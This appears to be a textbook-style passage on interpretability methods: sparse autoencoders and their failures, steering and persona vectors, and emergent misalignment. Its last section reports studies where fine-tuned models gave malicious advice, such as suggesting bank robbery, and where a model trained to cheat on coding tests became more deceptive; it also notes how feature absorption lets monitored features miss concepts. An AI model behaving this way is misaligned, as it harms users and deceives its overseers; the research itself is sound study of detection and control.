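Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the data. A dictionary with *N* live features had about a 50% chance of including a concept that appeared slightly less than once in *N* tokens. Reaching the same odds for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore take about a billion live features. The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full list, and that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more computation than training the model. The reconstruction can still contain a concept that has no feature of its own, because several broader features can specify it together.

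Larger dictionaries also split concepts that smaller ones represent with a single feature. The smallest dictionary had one "San Francisco" feature, the next had two, and the largest had eleven, so we can't determine how many features the model has by counting those in a dictionary.

The sparsity penalty can also distort features that the autoencoder has already found. Suppose the dictionary in the example has room for a third direction, (3, 3). The autoencoder can then give "chats" its own feature. The encoder can separate the words because *h*₁ − *h*₂ is positive only for "chat", *h*₂ − *h*₁ only for "cats", and *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 3 only for "chats". The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty for "chats" falls from 4.47*λ* to 4.24*λ*. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the "French" feature is inactive on the French word "chats", because a narrower feature represents that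 word instead.

David Chanin and colleagues found this problem in language models in 2024 and named it *feature absorption*. It matters for monitoring, because anyone watching the "French" feature would miss "chats". The example also shows that the problem comes from the penalty rather than from poor training. The sum of two directions is never longer than their two lengths added together, so the penalty generally favours merging features that occur together whenever the dictionary has room.

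### The unexplained remainder

An autoencoder that explains 65% of the variance leaves 35% unexplained. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this remainder in three open models (two versions of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B). They fitted a linear map to predict the error vector, *h* − *ĥ*, from the activation vector *h*. The map explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder, and they summarise this as about half. A linear formula predicted the size of the error even better, usually explaining 70% to 95% of its variance.

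Missing features would produce an error of this kind. If the dictionary in the example had no plural direction, the error would be (1, 2) for "cats" and "chats" and zero for the other two words. The linear formula (2*h*₂ − *h*₁)/3 × (1, 2) predicts this error exactly. The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionaries grew, as one would expect if larger dictionaries fill such gaps.

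In the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, the non-linear part of the error stayed roughly constant while the dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude. If the trend continues, larger dictionaries alone will never remove it. The researchers also trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. These left 59% of the variance unexplained in the non-linear part and 54% in the linear part, and the features from the non-linear part were slightly harder to interpret. The differences are small, but they suggest that the non-linear part contains fewer undiscovered directions.

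Some of the non-linear error may come from the autoencoder, whose encoder is itself a non-linear function, so the error doesn't measure how much of the model is non-linear. Engels and colleagues found that the reconstruction alone predicted half of the non-linear error, but warned that this figure may be misleading because the error is partly calculated from the reconstruction. When they used a stronger encoding method, the total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5% but the non-linear error barely changed, so choosing better feature values is not enough to remove it.

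Because the reconstructions miss some of the variance, a model predicts text less accurately when researchers substitute them for its original activations. OpenAI reported in 2024 that passing GPT-4's activations through a dictionary of 16 million features reduced its performance to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. In Gemma 2 9B, the linear and non-linear parts of the reconstruction error each contributed to the drop in accuracy roughly in proportion to their size.

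Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that reconstruction errors did more harm than random changes of the same size, which suggested that autoencoders discard something especially important. Later work compared the errors with differences between two real activation vectors, instead of with random vectors, and found no such effect. A random vector probably has little effect because it mostly points along directions that the model hardly uses.

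### Comparisons with probes and random networks

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Probes on autoencoder features did worse than plain linear probes on the activation vectors, particularly on prompts unlike the training examples. The team decided to make autoencoder research a lower priority.

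The result is less surprising given that an autoencoder computes its features from the activation vector. The features can't contain information that the vector lacks, and the reconstruction error shows that they lose some. The features could still help by making the relevant information easier to find, but a plain probe with enough labelled examples can find it directly.

Templeton and colleagues had compared the two methods using only a few examples. They subtracted the activations for negative examples from those for positive ones, and used the difference as both a probe and a steering vector. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them. Most of the directions also failed to steer the model as intended, even where an autoencoder feature chosen with the same examples succeeded. The researchers cautioned that this doesn't show such methods are useless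 in general. The two comparisons are compatible because the dictionary, which has already learned from a large amount of unlabelled text, needs few examples, while a probe needs more but can then use everything in the activations.

Their other defence is that a dictionary can reveal features that nobody thought to look for. They cite Othello-GPT, where researchers first probed for disc colour instead of ownership, and argue that dictionary learning would not have required an assumption about which one the model represents. However, an autoencoder might not have found the board. Robert Aizi reported in 2024 that autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features in Othello-GPT.

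Researchers usually judge large dictionaries by automated interpretability. A language model reads passages on which a feature is active and describes what they share, and a second step tests whether the description predicts where else the feature is active. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on the open Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. Features from a control in which each token received a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance.

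A random network still turns the same word into similar activations, and any given word is rare in text, so an autoencoder can find features such as "the word *lead*", which are easy to describe but don't depend on training. Heap and colleagues also found that features in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The scores didn't reflect this difference, so the researchers recommend measuring how abstract features are as well as how easily a model can describe them. Adam Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones, probably because useful chess concepts don't correspond to single rare tokens.

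In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained model, Gemma 2 2B, and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each of the 73,728 directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
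| Descriptions predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Concept readable from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Edits change only the intended fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The table compares a fully trained autoencoder with a partly trained one, because training can still change the restricted version's directions substantially. Each direction can combine 0.8 times its starting direction with 0.6 times any perpendicular one, which gives it a cosine of 0.6 with the feature that training is moving it towards. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

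When the researchers froze the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. The only test without a drop was reading a concept from a single feature, where both versions scored 0.70 in one setting. Among tens of thousands of directions, some will match a concept by chance, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned anything.

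A second experiment used artificial data, for which the true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues stored 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in language, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%, almost always the most common ones. We therefore can't tell from the variance explained, such as the 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet, how many of the learned directions are features of the model.

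The test is hard because, by the previous section's estimate for random directions, 20 active features in 100 dimensions disturb each reading by about 0.45, nearly half the strength of a true signal. It isn't impossible, though, since the best design recovered 99.9% of the directions when all features were equally common. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not "a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". A new design that clearly beats the random versions would pass a test that current ones mostly fail. Even then, as Shi and colleagues note, an accurate description of a feature doesn't establish that the model uses it.

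### What a dictionary returns for a curved feature

Some features, such as the days of the week, lie on a curve in activation space, so they don't fit the assumption of one direction per feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the interpretability company Goodfire, examines how autoencoders represent such features.

Four directions (east, north, west and south) are enough to rebuild every point on a circle of radius 1, with at most two active at once. The researchers call this *capture*, because a small, fixed group of features serves as coordinates for the whole curve. But the north-east point needs 0.71 of east and 0.71 of north, for a penalty of 1.41*λ*, while a single direction pointing to it would have a penalty of only *λ*. As with "chats", the penalty favours the narrower feature if the dictionary has room. The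 researchers call the result *shattering* when each feature covers its own small piece of the curve.

In artificial data with known shapes, a strict limit on the number of active features produced shattering, and a limit of about four produced capture. With a looser limit, many overlapping features shared each stretch of the curve, which the researchers call *dilution*.

They then trained five autoencoder designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Rebuilding a curve took many more features than the dimensions it occupies. For calendar years, most designs learned some features that were active for years ending in the same digit and others that carried information about the decade. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes one feature for cold weather at one end of the curve and another for extreme heat at the other. Someone looking at these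 features one at a time would see several weather topics and could miss that the model represents temperature as a continuous scale.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover the curves by grouping features. Two features on the same curve need not point in similar directions, and comparing directions failed to reveal the groups. Instead, the researchers recorded which features were active (*s*ᵢ = 1) or inactive (*s*ᵢ = −1) on each input and fitted an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

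probability of a pattern ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ*s*ᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs. The constant *a*ᵢ accounts for how often feature *i* is active overall. *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the others. Features that capture a curve together should have positive links, and features that divide it between them should have negative ones, so a strong link of either sign suggests that two features belong to the same curve.

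This method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without using labels. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracked how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement was.

The researchers use this geometry to defend autoencoders against some of the earlier criticism. Autoencoders trained twice on the same data often learn different features, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists among the method's failures. This could happen because a curve can be divided into features in many equally good ways. Steering with a single feature may fail because it pushes the activation vector off the curve, and automated descriptions may fail because each feature covers only part of the curve.

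This defence is plausible for features known to be curved, but the evidence comes from only a few of them, and the defence doesn't explain why partly random dictionaries score so well. Many features respond to more than one thing, which makes the links between them less clear, so Bhalla and colleagues call grouping an unreliable workaround until someone builds a tool that looks for curves directly.

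## Steering vectors: how they are made and how often they work

A sparse autoencoder learns millions of directions, and researchers then have to find out what each one does. If they already know which behaviour they want to change, they can get a direction for it with much less work. They average a model's activation vectors over examples that show the behaviour and over examples that don't, then subtract one average from the other.

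In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues made steering vectors this way from a single pair of texts and called the method *activation addition*. To make a model's output more positive, for example, they subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference. The same year, Nina Panickssery and colleagues refined the method into *contrastive activation addition*, which averages over hundreds of pairs. They steered two chat versions of Llama 2 on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, and usually got the best results in the middle layers. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses a request. Researchers have since used similar vectors, called persona vectors, for character traits.

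### The recipe

The training data for contrastive activation addition are questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. To steer a model towards impatience, one question might offer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The procedure has four steps:

1. Append the impatient answer to the question, run the model, and record the activation vector **a**⁺ at the answer token in one layer.
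2. Do the same with the patient answer to get **a**⁻.
3. Average the differences over all *N* questions: **s** = (1/*N*) Σ (**a**ᵢ⁺ − **a**ᵢ⁻).
4. When the model answers a new question, replace the activation vector *h* in that layer with *h* + *α***s**.

The multiplier *α* sets the strength, and a negative *α* steers away from the behaviour. Both vectors in a pair come from the same question, so most of what they encode about its topic and wording should cancel out.

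Researchers choose which layer to steer by trial and error. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tried every layer on a separate set of questions. They chose layer 13 of 32 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat because the best layer was nearly the same for many behaviours. Making a vector takes few examples. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that for most behaviours, a vector made from 150 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one made from 500.

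### A vector that works on average

Suppose activation vectors have two numbers. The first rises with impatience, and the second is higher when the answer is "Yes" than when it is "No". The training data consist of two questions:

| Question | Impatient answer | Activation with impatient answer | Activation with patient answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would you take $10 now over $100 next week? | Yes | (3, 4) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |
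| Would you wait a week to get $100 instead of $10? | No | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

The average difference is **s** = (1, 1). The first number is the impatience we wanted, and the second is an unwanted push towards "Yes". "Yes" is the impatient answer to one question and "No" is the impatient answer to the other, but the push doesn't cancel out in the average because the choice between "Yes" and "No" changes the activations more in the first question than in the second.

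The later layers then use the activation vector to compute the impatient answer's score minus the patient answer's score. Suppose this difference is *h*₁ + 2*h*₂ when "Yes" is the impatient answer and *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ when "No" is. Adding (1, 1) raises the difference by 3 on the first kind of question and lowers it by 1 on the second. If both kinds are equally common, the average effect is +1, which looks like success even though the difference falls on half of the questions. Doubling *α* doubles both effects. Adding (1, 0) instead would raise the difference by 1 on every question, so impatience has a suitable direction in this example, but the recipe failed to isolate it.

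### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues measured how often this happens. They steered Llama 2 Chat and a 14-billion-parameter chat model from the Qwen family on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them written by a language model to test for a particular behaviour or personality trait. For each question, they applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the model's score for the matching answer minus its score for the other. They then fitted a straight line to these differences and called its slope *steerability*. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

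Steerability varied widely between questions for every behaviour. For several behaviours, steering had the opposite of its intended effect (a negative slope) on almost half of the questions. For some of these, the questions fell into two clusters, one of which responded in the wrong direction. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, which hide such reversals.

Part of the variation came from the answer format, as in the invented example. The researchers had randomised which answer was labelled "A" and which was labelled "Yes", but vectors still worked better when the matching answer had a particular label. The better label was B for a set of questions about accepting correction and A for a set about the model's awareness of being a language model. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter doesn't remove this difference, because the letter changes the vector's effect.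 The labels explained much of the variation for some behaviours but little for others.

Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77). Tan and colleagues infer that steerability mostly depends on the dataset. However, both models answered the same questions in the same format, so the correlation could come from the behaviours themselves or from the way the questions test them.

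They also applied vectors made from plain prompts to prompts with an added instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer with plain prompts were usually easy to steer with the instruction added, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though the vectors had a weaker effect on average. The vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a limitation, since people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

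### Why some behaviours are easier to steer

Braun looked for an explanation in the training activations. He used Llama 2 Chat and 36 of the same behaviours, with 250 pairs to make each vector and 500 questions to test it. Steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. This measure counts a tiny decrease the same as a large one, so a vector with no consistent effect would score about 50% by chance.

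Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would be steerable.

*Directional agreement* is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. In the invented example, the differences (1, 3) and (1, −1) have cosine similarities of 0.89 and 0 with (1, 1), so the agreement is their average, 0.45. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer reversals.

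Disagreement also shortens the steering vector, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. Individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable ones. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector would be 1 divided by this ratio. Even for the most steerable behaviours, that is about 0.5, so a typical difference would point roughly 60° away from the steering vector.

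*Separability* describes how far apart the two kinds of answer lie along the steering vector. Braun projected each activation vector onto the line through the two averages and calculated

*d*′ = distance between the two averages / typical spread within each group.

The two groups overlap substantially when *d*′ is low and hardly at all when it is high. At high *d*′, adding the vector moves nearly all the negative examples into the region of the positive ones. Like agreement, separability correlated significantly with the size of the effect and the share of reversals.

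For comparison, Braun fitted linear classifiers to the same activations. The classifiers separated the two groups almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. But a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions perfectly, whatever their labels, so this result does not show that the model represents those behaviours linearly along some other direction. Testing the classifiers on new examples would be more informative.

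Braun then tried to make better vectors by adding instructions, worked examples or both to the training prompts. The seven types of prompt produced different vectors for the same behaviour, with average cosine similarities between types as low as 0.07. None was consistently better, and each type moved between 29% and 43% of test questions the wrong way. Braun concludes that the problem lies in how the model represents the behaviour and that better training data can't solve it.

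The same experiment weakens the case that agreement between training differences causes steering to succeed. Adding instructions or worked examples increased agreement but did not improve steering. This is probably because an instruction repeated in every prompt adds much the same difference each time, even if it has little to do with how the model later answers. Agreement can therefore help researchers compare behaviours under one recipe, but a recipe with higher agreement won't necessarily steer better. However, all test questions used the original format, which may have favoured vectors made from that format and hidden some improvement.

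### Predicting success from the output layer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a way to predict where a steering vector will work before making one. It uses the *logit lens*, an established tool that applies the model's final token-scoring step to the activation vectors of earlier layers. Billa defines a concept's *linear accessibility* at a layer as the share of prompts for which the correct next token already gets the highest score there.

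To test the predictor, Billa wrote sets of prompts with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". The steering vector was the average activation for prompts with one answer minus the average for the others. Billa measured success by how much the vector raised the probability of the target word. The table shows some results for Gemma 2 2B, each at its best layer.

| Answers | Linear accessibility | Rise in probability |
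|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.41 | 0.198 |
| metal / wood | 0.38 | 0.167 |
| even / odd | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| solid / liquid | 0.21 | 0.146 |
| loud / quiet | 0.01 | 0.000 |

Across up to 24 such concepts, the rank correlation between accessibility and the effect of steering was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from the many concepts that had almost no accessibility and almost no effect. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, of which each model had only 9 to 14, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three.

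Billa suggests that because the model's output step is roughly linear, adding a vector to the residual stream adds that vector's own word scores to the output. Steering should therefore succeed if the vector gives the target word a high score. The vector for "even" and "odd" does not meet this condition. When Billa applied the output step to it, more than 13,000 other tokens scored higher than the target.

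This account also explains why the choice of layer matters. Billa tested five broader concept families in Gemma, such as arithmetic and sequences of days or months, and accessibility was zero in the first 16 of 26 layers for all of them. Steering in the middle layer had almost no effect for these families. In another test, a vector for "Paris" minus "London" had no effect in the middle layer, but at layer 22 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

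These results may differ from the work on behaviours, where middle layers worked well, because Billa tested almost entirely prompts with a one-word answer. A vector added shortly before the output can raise the probability of a word without changing much else. When Billa steered another small model in the same way, the model wrote that the British government was in Paris and then added that the French government was there too. The vector clearly promoted the word "Paris", but we can't tell whether it changed the model's representation of where the British government sits. A trait such as sycophancy has no single word to promote, so the later layers need to process the added vector further.

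Billa also trained linear probes, which reached over 93% accuracy at every layer, including layers where steering had no effect. At the layer where the probe for sequences was most accurate, steering raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, "November". If the probe's task was to pick these out, always answering "not November" would be right 98% of the time. The mismatch between the two layers still shows that probe accuracy is a bad guide to where to steer.

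A small non-linear network trained on the activations could predict the right answers from much earlier layers than the logit lens could. For sequences, it was 91% accurate at layer 5. Billa describes such concepts as present but non-linearly encoded, and expects simple steering to fail on them. This conclusion is too strong, because the logit lens applies one fixed linear map, while the network's map was trained. A concept could be encoded linearly along a direction that the output step doesn't use. Adding a trained linear correction to the lens raised accessibility for geography at layer 22 from 0.26 to 0.70, so at least some of the missing information was linearly encoded.

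Billa counted a prompt as a failure if the target was not the model's top prediction, and sorted the failures into four types by the geometry of their activations. The shares of each type cover three concept families.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | What the activations look like | Billa's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | They point away from the steering vector | The model doesn't encode the concept for this prompt |
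| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | They resemble those of successful prompts | The correct word narrowly loses, ranking second to fifth |
| Chaotic | 10–27% | Small random changes have large effects on the output | The layer is unstable, so a neighbouring one may work |
| Low engagement | about 10% | They barely respond to changes or point along the vector | The model doesn't process the prompt in the relevant way |

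The ranges are wide and the clusters overlap considerably, so the percentages may not carry over to other concepts. The distinction is still useful because a different layer might fix a chaotic failure, but no steering method can be expected to supply knowledge the model lacks.

### AxBench: steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with asking the model to talk about a concept, such as baseball, and with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. It tested two layers each in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, with 500 concepts per layer taken from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, most methods could learn from 144 examples, half of them responses that included the concept and half ordinary responses.

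In the steering test, the model answered general instructions while each method tried to bring in the concept. A language model then gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three qualities: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that is full of baseball but unreadable scores 0, where an ordinary average would give it 1.33. The researchers chose the strength of each intervention on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

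Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Difference of means did worse than both, and sparse autoencoders did worse still. Among methods that edit activations, only a new one, ReFT-r1, came close to prompting and fine-tuning. It trains a single vector both to detect the concept and to make the model produce it. So one direction can steer fairly well on this test if it is trained to do so.

The ranking changed in a second test, which measured how well each method detected whether a text contained the concept. Difference of means was among the best at this. The same vector can therefore be good for detecting a concept but mediocre for steering a model toward it.

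The way AxBench builds its examples also put difference of means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini wrote the responses that contained the concept, while the model under test wrote the ordinary ones. The difference between the averages may therefore include GPT-4o mini's writing style as well as the concept, much as the vector for impatience included "Yes".

Autoencoders were at a different disadvantage in AxBench, which relied on automatic descriptions of their features. If a description is wrong, the feature steers towards something other than what the judge checks for. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They checked how well each feature's activity predicted each tag, discarded features that scored low on an established measure of influence over the output, and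 kept the 50 best matches. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature.

With this selection, autoencoders came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an advantage, because developers trained the model to follow instructions. Their selection also favours autoencoders, because it tests only a dictionary's most promising features, while AxBench tests how well a dictionary can steer towards a concept chosen in advance. Both results can be true if a dictionary contains some very good steering vectors but doesn't cover every concept someone might want.

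Templeton and colleagues had found that difference vectors did worse than autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they had made each vector from only a few examples, whereas AxBench provides 144.

### Side effects

A vector that changes the intended behaviour can also make the rest of the output worse. Panickssery and colleagues found that strong steering lowered the quality of free text, as judged by GPT-4 and human readers. But at *α* = 1 and *α* = −1, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by only a few percentage points. Subtracting their sycophancy vector slightly improved scores on a test of truthfulness.

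Braun describes two likely causes of the damage. First, the vector may contain other features. In the invented example, steering towards impatience would also make the model say "Yes" more often to unrelated questions. Second, a large step can produce activation vectors unlike any that the later layers received during training. Steering along a curve instead of a straight line is one attempt to avoid this.

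To measure side effects, Billa added steering vectors on 50 unrelated prompts and calculated the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's predictions shifted. In Gemma, the vector for "Europe" and "Asia" raised the probability of its target about 1.5 times as much as the one for "mammal" and "bird", but it disturbed unrelated prompts about six times as much. Longer vectors caused more disturbance, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Comparing two vectors at the same *α* can therefore be misleading, since one may be much longer than the other.

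Some methods are designed to limit the side effects of steering. In 2024, Chalnev and colleagues fitted a linear function to predict which autoencoder features a steering vector would activate, then used it to construct vectors that activate one chosen feature and as few others as possible.

### What success and failure say about linearity

Tan and colleagues explain why successful steering on familiar prompts is weak evidence that the model represents a concept linearly, although people often rely on it. Any smooth function looks linear up close, just as the surface of the Earth looks flat from the ground. A small step in a suitable direction will therefore change almost any feature the model uses, including one that lies on a curve. The linear representation hypothesis makes the stronger claim that the same direction works everywhere.

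A vector would be better evidence if it had the intended effect on nearly all inputs, including new kinds of prompt, and if that effect grew in proportion to *α*. The transfer tests by Tan and colleagues are a step towards this, with mixed results. Steering within a conversation is another test, because some directions change meaning as the conversation goes on. Even a vector that passes these tests might work through a related feature or by promoting particular words, as the "Paris" vector may have done.

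A steering vector's failure also doesn't show that the model lacks a fixed direction for the behaviour. In the invented example, the model represented impatience along a fixed direction, but the vector failed on half of the questions because it also contained "Yes". Other failures come from the wrong layer or strength, or from a fact the model doesn't know. One name may also cover several behaviours, each with its own direction. If a test for "power-seeking" mixed questions about money with questions about politics, the average of two good directions might work poorly for both.

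Braun argues that behaviours with low agreement need non-linear methods or methods that use more than one direction. The geometry fits this explanation, but he didn't test such methods on the behaviours where steering failed. Distinguishing a curved representation from a badly estimated direction would require optimising a single vector for each of those behaviours, as ReFT-r1 does for its concepts, and then checking whether a more flexible edit works better on new questions.

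## Character traits as directions

Contrastive activation addition requires someone to write questions with two answers for each behaviour. In a 2025 Anthropic study, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated this step for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Their method takes a short description of a trait and produces a direction called a *persona vector*. They used persona vectors to monitor and steer models, detect changes in character after fine-tuning, and filter training data.

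### From a description to a direction

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure:

1. Turn the description into two kinds of instruction, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both.
3. Have a second model, the judge, score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard answers that score too low.
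4. Take the difference of means as in contrastive activation addition, but average over all tokens of the remaining answers.

Because these activations come from free text, the vector is unlikely to contain the accidental push towards "A" or "Yes" that the multiple-choice vectors contained. But it may contain anything else that an instruction to be evil changes, such as a theatrical tone.

Researchers measure a trait by projecting the model's activations onto the trait's vector. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested these readings on system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) written to request a trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the readings for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. The result for hallucination may be weak because a model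 makes things up mostly when it doesn't know the answer, which depends more on the question than on the system prompt. The test compares the readings with what the prompts requested, and a model doesn't always do what its prompt requests.

Trait directions form early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits from 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published intermediate versions, and found the first usable vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors steered the finished chat model even though their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3. At that similarity, a step of length 1 along an early vector moves the activations about 0.3 along the final vector and 0.95 perpendicular to it. Quite different directions can therefore have the intended effect, so successful steering doesn't identify one exact direction for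 a trait.

Persona vectors also seem to combine by simple arithmetic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a study that found this with ten vectors, one for each end of the five standard dimensions of human personality.

### Adding a trait to prevent it

Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning can push a model along a persona vector, sometimes unintentionally. One remedy is to subtract the vector whenever the model answers. Another is *preventative steering*, which adds the vector during fine-tuning. Suppose that training on sycophantic answers would normally shift the activations by **v**. If researchers add **v** themselves, the model already fits those answers, so training does little to change the weights in that direction. When they remove **v** afterwards, the model should return to its original character.

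Chen and Andy Arditi recommended this method because it preserved scores on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked whether it also preserved safety. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. They then repeated the training with the persona vector added at increasing strengths. The table shows how much of each trait remained at the highest strength and how often harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, succeeded after training on hallucinated answers.

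| Model | Sycophancy remaining | Hallucination remaining | Harmful requests that succeed, no steering | Harmful requests that succeed, highest strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76% | 70% | 91% | 6% |

MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength changed, so steering did little harm to general ability. But preventative steering only partly prevented the traits, and the hallucination vector affected refusals far more than hallucination.

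Training on hallucinated answers seems to have weakened refusals, and Tang and colleagues suggest that steering may mostly have counteracted this. Either way, the vector doesn't isolate hallucination. The side effect was welcome here, but with the sycophancy vector, harmful requests succeeded slightly more often in Llama (12% instead of 8%), and Qwen2.5 14B complied with more unsafe requests on another test (59% instead of 42%). Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

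### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model's character far more than its training data would suggest. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law and other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

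Two groups found simple directions behind misalignment. Anna Soligo and colleagues subtracted a misaligned model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to a normal model's activations made it misaligned, and removing that direction from many differently trained models made them more aligned.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning, steered with each one, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The feature with the strongest effect responded to the speech of morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. Adding these features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them suppressed misalignment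 in the fine-tuned versions.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the characters a model learns about in pretraining. Strengthening a feature for a villain makes bad advice more likely, which helps the model fit the fine-tuning data. But it also makes the model more likely to say other things a villain would say.

Activity in the toxic persona feature was also an early sign of misalignment. It rose noticeably when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only once about 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. The feature was also more active than normal in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored zero for misalignment but had become more deceptive on other tests.

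A single direction is still too simple a description of emergent misalignment. Steering with different features produced different kinds of bad behaviour, and no single feature reproduced the mixture found in a fine-tuned model. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that the feature whose activity fell most in misaligned models represents the normal assistant character. Strengthening it reduced their misalignment score to below 1%. Strong steering can also compensate for changes elsewhere in the model, so this result does not show that the weakened feature caused 99% of the problem.

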